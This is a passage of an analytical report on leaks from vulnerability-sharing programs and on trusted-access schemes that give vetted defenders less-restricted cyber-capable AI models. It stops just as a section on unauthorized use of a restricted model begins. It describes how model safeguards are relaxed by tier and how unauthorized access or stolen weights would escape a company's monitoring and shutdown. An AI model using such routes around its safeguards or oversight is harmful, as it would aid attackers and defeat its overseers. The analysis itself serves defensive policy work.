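Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* reported on July 25, 2025 that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP. Dustin Childs, head of threat awareness at the Zero Day Initiative, thought a leak was the most likely scenario. Cyber Security News quoted him saying that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits". His main evidence was that the first exploitation attempts came on the same day as Microsoft's third notice.

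Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Wire China that Chinese partners "are abusing this trusted process for distributing information". Other specialists told the magazine it was unusual for several groups to exploit the flaws at once. Microsoft had identified three: Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, which it describes as Chinese state groups, and Storm-2603, which it believes is based in China.

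The same-day match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to The Wire China, most partners received 24 hours' notice and a small group received up to two weeks. The June 24 notice came two weeks before the patch and the July 7 notice came one day before it, so they probably went to different groups. If so, most partners would have learned of the flaws only on July 7. For one of them to be the source, the leak and the first attacks would have had to happen within hours. Proof-of-concept code could make that possible, but a partner who had known since June 24 or July 3 is a more likely source.

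Several groups used the same exploit, so they must have shared it or had a common supplier, but that supplier could have discovered the flaws itself or stolen them from somebody outside MAPP. Adam Kozy, who runs the China-focused consultancy SinaCyber, described a pattern of Chinese hackers obtaining flaws shortly before they were patched. The 2012 case supports him, but the Exchange case is much weaker evidence because nobody has publicly shown that a partner leaked the flaws.

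### How much the dates can prove

Partners get notices every month, so an attack in the last few days before a patch will usually come after a notice, whether or not anyone leaked it. Observers would also have found an attack on June 25 or July 4 suspicious.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the timing of the SharePoint attacks suggests a leak. Assume that an attacker with no connection to MAPP was equally likely to strike first on any of the 54 days from May 15, around the time of the contest, to July 7. Microsoft sent its first notice on June 24, so such an attacker had about a one-in-four chance of striking first in the 14 days from that date on. If a leak would certainly have put the first attack within those 14 days, the timing is about four times as likely under a leak as under the alternatives. An initial estimate of a 10 percent chance of a leak would then rise to about 30 percent,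 and an estimate of 50 percent would rise to about 80 percent.

The assumptions behind this calculation are debatable. An independent attacker would have needed time after the contest to find the flaws and build an exploit, which makes the later days more likely and the timing less incriminating. But the calculation also assumes that an attack would come before the patch with or without a leak, and a leak makes such an early attack more likely. The dates justify investigating the partners, but any conclusion about a leak depends heavily on how common leaks from MAPP are, which outsiders do not know.

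Microsoft could use its own records to compare flaws it disclosed to partners early with similar flaws it disclosed late or not at all, and check whether attackers more often exploited the first group before the patch. It could also check whether those early attacks cluster after notices to one tier of partners. None of the reports on either case mentions such an analysis.

### Other ways to learn of the SharePoint flaws

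Independent discovery is plausible. The contest made it public in May that somebody could break into SharePoint, and skilled attackers could have started looking for the flaw then. Kaspersky found the exploit almost identical to one for a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2020, so anyone who knew the older attack well had a good place to start.

Attackers could not have used the July 8 patch to work out the attempts made on July 7, but they could have used it to prepare the mass attacks. Six days after the patch, Code White announced that it had reproduced the attack. Tenable reported that another researcher, Soroush Dalili, also reproduced it, with help from Google's AI model Gemini. Dalili published a missing piece of the method on July 17, the day of the first wave. Attackers with a leaked exploit had little reason to wait ten days while customers installed the patch, so the timing fits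 attackers who learned from the patch and the researchers' posts. Even if a partner leaked the flaws, the leak may have caused only a small part of the known damage.

Someone outside MAPP could also have leaked the information. Khoa, his employer and Microsoft knew of the flaws for more than a month before the first notice to partners, and Trend Micro presumably did too, as the contest's organizer. No public evidence implicates any of them. But Childs works for Trend Micro, so he had an interest in the question when he called a MAPP leak the most likely scenario.

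Information might also have leaked through Microsoft's engineers in China, as the German technology blog BornCity suggested in *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities*. The blog reported that staff in China had maintained SharePoint. They may have had the opportunity to pass on the flaws, but the blog offers no evidence that any of them did. The "transparency centers" where Microsoft had let the Chinese government inspect its source code can largely be ruled out as a channel, because David Cuddy, a Microsoft spokesman, told Bloomberg that nobody had visited one in China since 2019.

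Cuddy did not comment on the findings of Microsoft's investigation, but said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Satter reported on August 20 that Microsoft would not disclose the status of its investigation. Beijing denied any involvement in the SharePoint hacking. In July its embassy in Washington said that China opposed all cyberattacks and objected to "smearing others without solid evidence". In August an embassy spokesperson said they were not familiar with the details of the suspected leaks or Microsoft's response. Chinese officials did not say in these statements whether a Chinese partner had passed on Microsoft's guidance.

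### The restrictions announced in August 2025

On August 20 Microsoft announced that some partners would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. It had made the change in July, according to the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. The limits apply to partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". These include China, which adopted such rules in 2021. Microsoft did not say which companies it had restricted.

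These partners now receive what Cuddy called "a more general written description" of each flaw, at the same time as the patch. They previously received their information at least 24 hours before the patch, so they have lost their head start as well as the code, and their customers have lost the early protection. After the Exchange attacks, Microsoft had already considered limiting the data it shared with Chinese members, according to Bloomberg's sources.

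*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the decision "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. This overstates the evidence, since Microsoft could have made the same change because it only suspected a leak, or because it no longer wanted to rely on partners whose government could demand the information. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thought the current attention to China's cyber operations had probably put Microsoft under pressure to act.

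Cary called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese companies "have to respond to incentives from the government". That reason would hold even if no partner had leaked the SharePoint flaws. The restriction sorts partners by their legal obligations regardless of their conduct, so it removes early access from a Chinese firm that has always kept its promises but not from a dishonest partner in a country without such a law. The new limits also would not have stopped the attackers if they got the flaws from a researcher or from inside Microsoft.

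## Leaks from hacked channels and insiders

In its Exchange and SharePoint inquiries, Microsoft examined whether a partner had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Vulnerability details have also leaked without a partner doing so, when an outsider broke into the system that stored them or a single employee misused them. A non-disclosure agreement does not prevent break-ins, because it does not bind intruders and an honest firm can still have weak passwords.

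### Unpublished advisories from CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of security flaws and tells the companies concerned before it tells the public. In March 2003 someone calling himself Hack4life posted three of its unpublished advisories to Full Disclosure, a public mailing list. One described a weakness that the Kerberos developers at MIT had found in version 4 of their own system, which checks users' identities on a network.

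CERT/CC's *Cryptographic weakness in Kerberos Version 4 protocol* (2003) records that the center notified companies and software projects on March 5. MIT's *Cryptographic weaknesses in Kerberos v4 protocol* (2003) dates the leak to March 15, two days before MIT released its fix. MIT warned that an attacker who knew the protocol could "easily construct an exploit" from the leaked text, but it knew of none in circulation.

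CERT/CC began looking for the source by comparing which companies had received each advisory. Fifty had access to all three, according to CNET News' *Hacker says he leaked info on Unix flaw*, and Sean Hernan, who led the center's work on flaws, believed that one of them or an employee might be responsible. In June, Hack4life posted a fourth advisory, about a flaw in programs that read PDF files, ten days before the date he gave for its official release. Each new leak should have shortened the list of suspects, unless CERT/CC was sending its notices to much the same companies every time. CERT/CC's manager, Jeffrey Carpenter, told Fisher (2003), in *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak*, that he still did not know "which vendor it is".

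The June text came from a message CERT/CC had sent to vendors, so it had good reason to think a vendor was at fault, as Carpenter's phrase implies. But an intruder reading a vendor's email could have posted the same text, and so could a single employee acting against the firm's wishes.

CERT/CC had also notified more than 30 organizations of the Kerberos flaw on March 5, according to its list. At least six of them, including Microsoft and Juniper, turned out not to have the flaw in their products. The center could hardly have known this without asking, so some of the exposure came from having to find out who needed a fix.

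*CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* (Fisher, 2003) reported that government officials and private organizations began reviewing their disclosure procedures within days of the March leaks. CERT/CC's current guidance, *Intentional or Accidental Leaks*, tells everyone involved to be ready to end an embargo immediately if the secret gets out. It does not recommend punishing suspected leakers, though participants may choose whom to work with in future. After the March leaks, 50 companies were under suspicion and perhaps one was guilty, so punishing them all would have harmed almost only innocent companies.

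Developers had to follow that advice in September 2024, when a report on flaws in CUPS, a printing system used on Linux computers, leaked during its embargo. They had been discussing it on GitHub and on VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform, according to OpenPrinting's *cups-browsed Remote Code Execution vulnerability*. Three days before the leak came to light, Simone Margaritelli, who found the flaws, had posted publicly about a severe flaw in Linux systems without naming the software. Such a hint can help a determined attacker, but it does not explain how the full report appeared online. Esler (2024), who worked on security at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, confirmed that leak in *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities*. The developers had planned to disclose the flaws on October 6 but did so on September 26, the day they learned of the leak. Most of Ubuntu's fixes were ready by then,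 which limited the damage. Neither account identifies the leaker.

### The mailing list that an intruder was reading

Distributors of Linux and similar free operating systems used a private mailing list called vendor-sec to discuss flaws and agree on release dates for fixes. The list's administrators checked each membership request by hand to prevent leaks, according to Openwall's *vendor-sec*. By 2011 it had between 80 and 100 members, and its moderator, Marcus Meissner, considered a leak by one of them "always a possibility".

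The attacker broke into the mail server and installed a backdoor that exposed every message on the list. eWeek's *Linux Security Mailing List Infiltrated, Crippled by Hackers* (2011) reported that Meissner found the intrusion in late February and that the server's timestamps suggested it began on January 20, about five weeks earlier. He could not rule out an earlier start and did not know how the attacker had got in. The machine was old, and its volunteer administrators no longer had time to keep it secure.

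On March 3 Meissner disabled the backdoor and announced the break-in on a public list. The attacker read the announcement, returned to the server and wrecked it (Meissner, 2011, *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*). Meissner declared vendor-sec dead. If he had taken the server offline before the announcement, the members would have lost their list for a while, but investigators might have kept the evidence of how the attacker got in.

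Neither Meissner nor eWeek linked the stolen messages to any attack, so the only documented harm is the loss of the server and the list. The break-in could have done considerable harm, because it exposed the unfixed flaws of many distributors at once. By comparison, an intruder at one MAPP partner would see only the flaws that Microsoft, and for some years Adobe, was about to patch.

Openwall, an open-source security project, now hosts two lists for the same purpose. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the rules:

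- An embargo may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven.
- The server encrypts each message separately for each recipient.
- Members may share a secret only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix or, in rare cases, to protect essential systems.
- A member who causes a leak must report it urgently, investigate it and tell the list how far the information spread.

Encryption protects messages on their way from the server to the members. It protects less well against an intruder who controls the server, because the server has to decrypt each encrypted report before re-encrypting it for the members, and the subject lines are never encrypted. However a secret gets out, the 14-day limit restricts how long it remains useful for attacking unpatched systems, though it does not stop an intruder from reading the messages.

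### Two break-ins to bug databases

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, records flaws in a database called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only certain users can open those about unfixed security flaws. One of these users had apparently reused their Bugzilla password on another website, and a breach of that site exposed it. An attacker then used the password to log in to Bugzilla.

Mozilla (2015) announced the theft on September 4, 2015. *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), Mozilla's set of questions and answers about the incident, dates the earliest confirmed access to September 2014 and reports signs of access a year before that. The attacker therefore had the account for many months at least. Mozilla did not explain how it discovered the access.

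Bugzilla logged which entries each user opened, so Mozilla could tell that the attacker had read 185 restricted entries. Of these, 53 described severe flaws, 22 concerned minor security issues, and 110 were private for other reasons, such as containing proprietary information. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched Flaws Possibly Stolen From Microsoft in 2013 Hack* later mistakenly described all 185 as vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe flaws in the released version of Firefox by the time the attacker read about them.

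That left ten severe flaws that the attacker could have used against fully updated browsers. Mozilla fixed seven of them within 36 days of the attacker reading the entry, including two within a week. The other three took 131, 157 and 335 days, which together make up more than three-quarters of the total exposure time for the ten flaws. Fixing these three faster would have reduced that total far more than fixing the other seven faster, even if Mozilla had never noticed the intruder.

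Mozilla believes the attacker used one of the ten flaws, which it patched on August 6, 2015, to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine. The evidence of harm is stronger than for the 2012 MAPP leak, perhaps because the Bugzilla intruder had weeks or months to use most of the flaws before Mozilla patched them, compared with about a day in the MAPP case.

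Mozilla shut down the stolen account, reset privileged users' passwords and required two-factor authentication, which would probably have stopped this attacker, who had only a password. It also reduced the number of privileged users, began auditing their activity more closely, and limited what each could see, so that a stolen account would reveal less.

A similar break-in at Microsoft is less certain. In early 2013 hackers got into several large technology companies through a flaw in the Java programming language. Microsoft acknowledged in *Recent Cyberattacks* (2013) that malicious software had infected "a small number of computers" but did not mention a bug database. Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017) cited five former employees who said the hackers had also reached the database where Microsoft tracked unfixed flaws in Windows and other products.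 They said little more than a password protected it.

Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this. Reuters interviewed the five separately, which makes their account credible, and Microsoft's reply did not clearly contradict it. A spokesman told SecurityWeek that the company had found no evidence of information "being stolen and used in subsequent attacks", which could be true even if the hackers had copied the whole database.

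According to the former employees, Microsoft compared the dates of attacks on other organizations with the dates when flaws entered the database and when they were patched. Hackers had used some of the same flaws, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to settle the question. It relied partly on automatic crash reports, but skilled attacks often cause no crash, and the most sensitive machines are the least likely to send reports. The study therefore had the same weakness as the later date-based arguments about SharePoint.

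The former employees said Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months. The company also cut the database off from the rest of its network and required two forms of authentication. Reuters did not report how long the hackers had been inside. If the account is right, Microsoft lost control of its own list of unfixed flaws less than a year after it expelled DPTech.

### An employee at HackerOne

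HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outside researchers who report flaws to them. In 2022 one of its employees took researchers' confidential reports and sent them to the same companies under another name to collect a second reward. The employee had started on April 4 and was responsible for sorting incoming reports for many customers.

On June 22, a customer told HackerOne about a report it had received from an anonymous person using the name "rzlr". The report used intimidating language and closely resembled one the customer already had. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence and gave HackerOne detailed reasons. According to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*, HackerOne checked its access logs and found that only one employee had opened every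 report that customers found suspicious. Payment records connected the rewards to that employee's bank account.

According to a timeline published by The Stack, the company identified its suspect within 11 hours, cut off access and locked the laptop within a day, and only then interviewed the employee. Because the lockout came before the interview, the employee had no chance to destroy evidence the way the vendor-sec attacker had.

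HackerOne might have caught the scheme sooner. The software company Sage told The Stack that someone using the same name had contacted it on May 9, more than six weeks before the other customer's complaint. Sage directed the person to HackerOne's platform, where the report duplicated an older one, and Sage paid nothing. Duplicate reports are so common that this one was unlikely to raise suspicions of theft.

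The known harm was small. The employee contacted seven customers and collected a handful of rewards, and HackerOne found no other misuse of the reports. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, noted that an employee who passed flaws to attackers might have been harder to catch. This employee wrote to the companies whose reports had been taken, and one of them noticed.

HackerOne's usual safeguards did not prevent the theft. The company had checked the employee's background, criminal record and references, and acknowledged that these checks "did not screen out the threat actor", as quoted in TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. The employee also had no more access than the work required. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, said that reading the reports was central to the job. A contractor may need similar access, and in April 2026 unauthorized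 users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted AI model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

HackerOne promised better logging, stronger separation of customers' data and stricter screening of new staff. It also planned to hire people to watch for insider threats and to build software that flags unusual access, according to its own report, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*. Such software can't easily detect a dishonest employee who opens the same reports an honest one would.

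### Whom to tell first: Spectre and Meltdown

Choosing whom to tell can cause a dispute even when nobody has shown that a recipient leaked anything. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that could let a program read data belonging to others. Intel and other companies kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes. They planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but press reports forced them to publish on January 3.

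Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before telling the US government. Intel said it had planned to brief the government, but the news came out too early. Critics worried that Beijing could have learned of the flaws through these companies and exploited them. But Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba rents computing power to other businesses, so both had customers to protect and needed time to prepare.

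Telling governments first would also be risky, because some collect flaws for spying. Reuters noted in its article on the Microsoft break-in that the 2017 WannaCry attacks, which hit British hospitals, used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency.

### Escape routes

The table leaves out the CERT/CC and CUPS leaks, whose routes remain unknown.

| Route | Example | How it came to light | Safeguard that fell short |
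|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal partner | DPTech, 2012, according to Microsoft | A researcher recognized his own work in a public file | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Insider | HackerOne, 2022 | A customer complained, and access logs pointed to one employee | Background checks |
| Stolen account | Mozilla, 2015 | Mozilla has not explained | Password without a second login step |
| Hacked channel | vendor-sec, 2011 | The moderator noticed the break-in after about five weeks | Manual checks on new members |

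## How trusted-access schemes for AI models work, and how they differ

A partner in an early-warning program can leak only what the software company sent it, but AI companies have begun giving outside organizations models that can find previously unknown flaws and write exploits for them. In a trusted-access scheme, an AI company gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) in February 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began Project Glasswing in April 2026.

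### Why ordinary users get more refusals

A request to an AI model to find a software flaw usually doesn't show why the person wants to find it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords. It also uses automated filters, called classifiers, to check for signs of suspicious activity.

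These safeguards also hinder honest security staff. As of October 2026, Anthropic's public models had filters that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A trusted-access scheme relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme on April 7 with eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the total at about 40, which seems to leave out the launch partners.

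All of them could use Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Anthropic expected partners to search their own and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, secure the computers on their networks and run penetration tests. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay by volume. Partners send requests to the model through Anthropic's own service or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and never hold a copy.

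On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organizations are based in more than 15 countries and work in fields such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Anthropic chose organizations for which an attacker compromising their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

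By Anthropic's own count, the first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, so some of these may turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic also reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, which suggests that many of the flaws were real.

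Anthropic had a second, less selective scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted security professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. In August it announced that the program would offer the security skills of a newer restricted model, Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On October 6 it reorganized the program into three tiers and said that Glasswing's members would move into the highest one. Glasswing's formal successor is therefore a program that anyone can apply to, although the top tier remains hard to enter.

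### Trusted Access for Cyber, February to November 2026

OpenAI instead started with individual users. It launched TAC on February 5 as a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI expected other companies to release models with similar skills soon, including some that anyone could download, and wanted defenders to have its models before then.

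In April OpenAI added tiers with stricter checks, and users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, most of them banks and security firms. OpenAI also gave the model to American and British government institutes for testing. Five of the 17 companies were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. CrowdStrike also belongs to MAPP. An intruder inside a firm that belongs to all three programs might reach Microsoft's advance guidance and the restricted models of two AI companies.

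By May 7, TAC had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with sample requests. The default version of GPT-5.5 declined to write proof-of-concept code for a published flaw. The version for TAC users wrote the code but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local system. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

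That changed with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the model on August 10, along with two new access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is OpenAI's range of security products, and by June OpenAI was describing TAC as the rules that govern it. Blue gives approved users the general models with relaxed safeguards, and Red adds the specialized cyber models.

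Blue access makes almost no difference for the most dangerous requests. In a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of requests for advanced attack techniques from ordinary users and 2.0 percent from Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. The test measured whether the models complied, so a completed request may still have produced code that didn't work. But the gap is so large that an attacker hoping to misuse TAC would gain far more from a Red account than from a Blue one.

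Meanwhile, the general models were also becoming more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it had reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI released the model broadly in September with stronger restrictions. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. On November 5 OpenAI added another special model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test.

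### The terms in force in December 2026

The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of December 2 and those of OpenAI as of November 30.

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
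| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users each | The same |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each | The same |
| OpenAI: Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, sorting reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models; GPT-6 Astra only within an organization that also has Red |
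| OpenAI: Red | Advanced authorized testing, controlled research on flaws | Organizations | The general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

These terms change quickly. On November 21, OpenAI still limited relaxed safeguards on Astra to Red users, but nine days later some Blue users had them too.

An individual who applies to TAC must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI may ask an organization about its security skills, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and organizations for their registration details. The Red Team tier also requires evidence of past security work.

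In April, Mythos was available to about 50 organizations that Anthropic had picked. In June, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. A scheme serving that many must rely more on standard checks than on knowing each member. By December, an individual bug hunter with a passport could apply for the lowest tier and, once approved, use a newer Mythos model within that tier's limits. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days.

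By contrast, Anthropic has paused the release of its most capable new models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, dates the essay to November 30 and reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model. In October, Anthropic had said that the verification program would include new models as they appeared. If it does, vetted users may for a time be the only outsiders with access to Anthropic's newest models.

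The two companies also restrict different things. OpenAI offers Astra to everyone with standard safeguards but restricts access to the permissive settings and the special models. Anthropic reserves models under the Mythos name for approved users, but it also sells the public Claude Fable, a Mythos-class model with strict filters, so the difference is smaller than it seems. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as converging on selective access, which means they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

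### A warning, a model and what the model finds

MAPP bans makers of penetration-testing tools, whereas OpenAI's Red level and Anthropic's two upper tiers exist largely for people who do such testing. MAPP can work with this ban because a partner only needs to recognize an attack to block it. Someone searching for unknown flaws often has to attack the software to learn whether a suspected flaw is real, so an AI company's scheme would lose much of its benefit if it excluded attackers' techniques.

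Both access and findings can leak from a trusted-access scheme. Access leaks when an unauthorized person uses the model, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Findings, the flaws that a user discovers with the model, leak when they reach someone who shouldn't know about them. The table compares both with the warnings that a program such as MAPP sends.

| | Early warning | Access to a model | Findings |
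|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner has | Facts about particular flaws | The use of a service | Facts about particular flaws |
| Where it is | Partners' files and employees' memories | The AI company's or a cloud provider's computers | The user's files and memory, and often the AI company's records |
| What a leak exposes | The flaws in the next update | Whatever the intruder can find before losing access | Every unpatched flaw in the leaked material |
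| Who can see it being used | Usually nobody | The AI company, if it keeps records | Usually nobody |
| Whether anyone can take it back | No | Yes, for future use | No |
| When the danger fades | As customers install the patch | When similar models are widely available | As customers install the patch, once there is one |

AI companies' main advantage over Microsoft is that they can cut off a user's access between one request and the next. When Microsoft expelled DPTech, DPTech kept everything it had already received. In August 2026 OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individuals after discovering an error in its checks. Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic reported in June that a US export-control directive had suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

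The switch works only while the model stays on the company's computers. Someone who stole the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, could run it elsewhere with no records and no way for anyone to shut it off. Members of these schemes don't receive the weights, so a dishonest member can't forward them as a MAPP partner can forward a document. OpenAI's precautions for Astra include encrypting saved copies of the model.

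Usage records can show that an account asked for exploit code, but often not whether the user meant to fix the software or attack it. Some organizations also have an exemption that lets them use Anthropic's program without the company keeping their data.

The larger disadvantage of sharing a model is that nobody can predict what a leak would expose. Microsoft knows which flaws it described to its partners in any month, and can rush out a patch if one leaks. An intruder with access to a model might use it against any software, including products whose makers have never heard of the scheme. The danger also lasts longer. A MAPP warning usually arrives days before the patch, whereas stolen access stays useful until the company notices or attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic guessed in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

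Findings can leak in the same ways as warnings, through a disloyal employee, a stolen password or a hacked mailing list. In some ways they are harder to protect. By the time Microsoft warns its partners, a patch is nearly ready. When a model finds a flaw, there may be no patch or release date, and the software's maker may not know of the problem. There can also be far more findings than warnings. The intruder at Mozilla saw details of 53 severe flaws, most of them already fixed. Early Glasswing partners had each found about 200 on average, and a thief who copied one partner's list would have had every flaw on it that was still unpatched.

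The AI companies also hold such lists. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. It reported them privately and published an account after Google issued a fix. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was still working to disclose more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which it did not name. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of each of its own unpatched findings. A hash is a short code that is computed from a text but does not reveal it. Once Anthropic publishes the text of a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April.

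An intruder with leaked access to a model who runs it on the same program as a trusted user also has a fair chance of finding the same flaw, even if the user's findings never leaked. A stolen list of flaws, however, doesn't let the thief use the model. This gives a company that must choose which to guard more closely a reason to put access first. That reason weakens once attackers have good models of their own, because stolen access then adds little, while a list of confirmed flaws still saves them the search.

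### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a small security firm has Anthropic's Defense Access and uses it to examine an accounting program made by another company. Anthropic's terms allow this because they count independent research followed by coordinated disclosure as the firm's own internal work. OpenAI's terms are narrower here, limiting users to systems and applications that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. That would seem to cover a copy on the firm's own machine but not the maker's servers. The dates below are invented.

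- **Day 1.** An analyst runs the model on the firm's copy of the program. It reports a flaw and helps confirm that the flaw is real. The analyst knows, and so might any colleague who can open the session. Anthropic keeps a record of it by default, and its staff may read that record if an automated check flags the work.
- **Day 3.** Two colleagues confirm the result and file their notes in the firm's internal system, where its administrators can read them.
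- **Day 5.** The firm reports the flaw to the maker, perhaps through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker's security team now knows, as does anyone who is secretly reading its mail.
- **Days 6 to 43.** The maker's engineers write and test a patch. If other products contain the same code, their makers have to know as well.
- **Day 44.** If the maker runs an early-warning program, it tells its partners. A program the size of MAPP would add about 80 firms.
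- **Day 45.** The maker publishes the patch, and anyone can study it. Customers who haven't installed it remain exposed.

Anthropic vetted only the first firm on this list. By day 44, dozens of organizations may know of the flaw, and most of them would have learned of it from the maker. If it leaked that day, investigators would have dozens of suspects, as CERT/CC did in 2003.

Now suppose that on day 10 Anthropic learns that an outsider has been using the firm's account, and withdraws the firm's access. The outsider can no longer use that account to look for more flaws in the accounting program or to develop an exploit for the one already found. If the outsider had only just got in and had not yet opened the old session, withdrawing access may prevent all of the harm.

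If the outsider has already copied the notes, withdrawing access leaves the accounting program's customers as exposed as before. The notes and any code that came with them still work, and the outsider can use both with another model, including one that anyone can download. An honest analyst at the firm still remembers the flaw, and the maker still has the report. Only a patch makes the stolen notes less useful, and in this example it is 35 days away.

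Anthropic's records could shorten that time. If the company had kept the session, it could see which flaws someone had used the account to find and tell the maker that an attacker might know about one of them. The maker could then release a patch early or publish a temporary defense, as the CUPS developers did when their embargo broke. If the firm were exempt from data retention, Anthropic would have to ask the firm for a list of the flaws.

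Cutting off the firm when it has done nothing wrong might also delay the patch. Its analysts know the flaw better than anyone outside the maker, and they may have been using the model to check whether the draft patch works. Without it, they would have to test by hand or with a weaker model.

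## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few people without Anthropic's approval reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview. They got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, and they still had access two weeks later, when a news report revealed it. Nobody has documented an attack that used their access. Most of what the public knows comes from one anonymous source.

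### Two weeks of access

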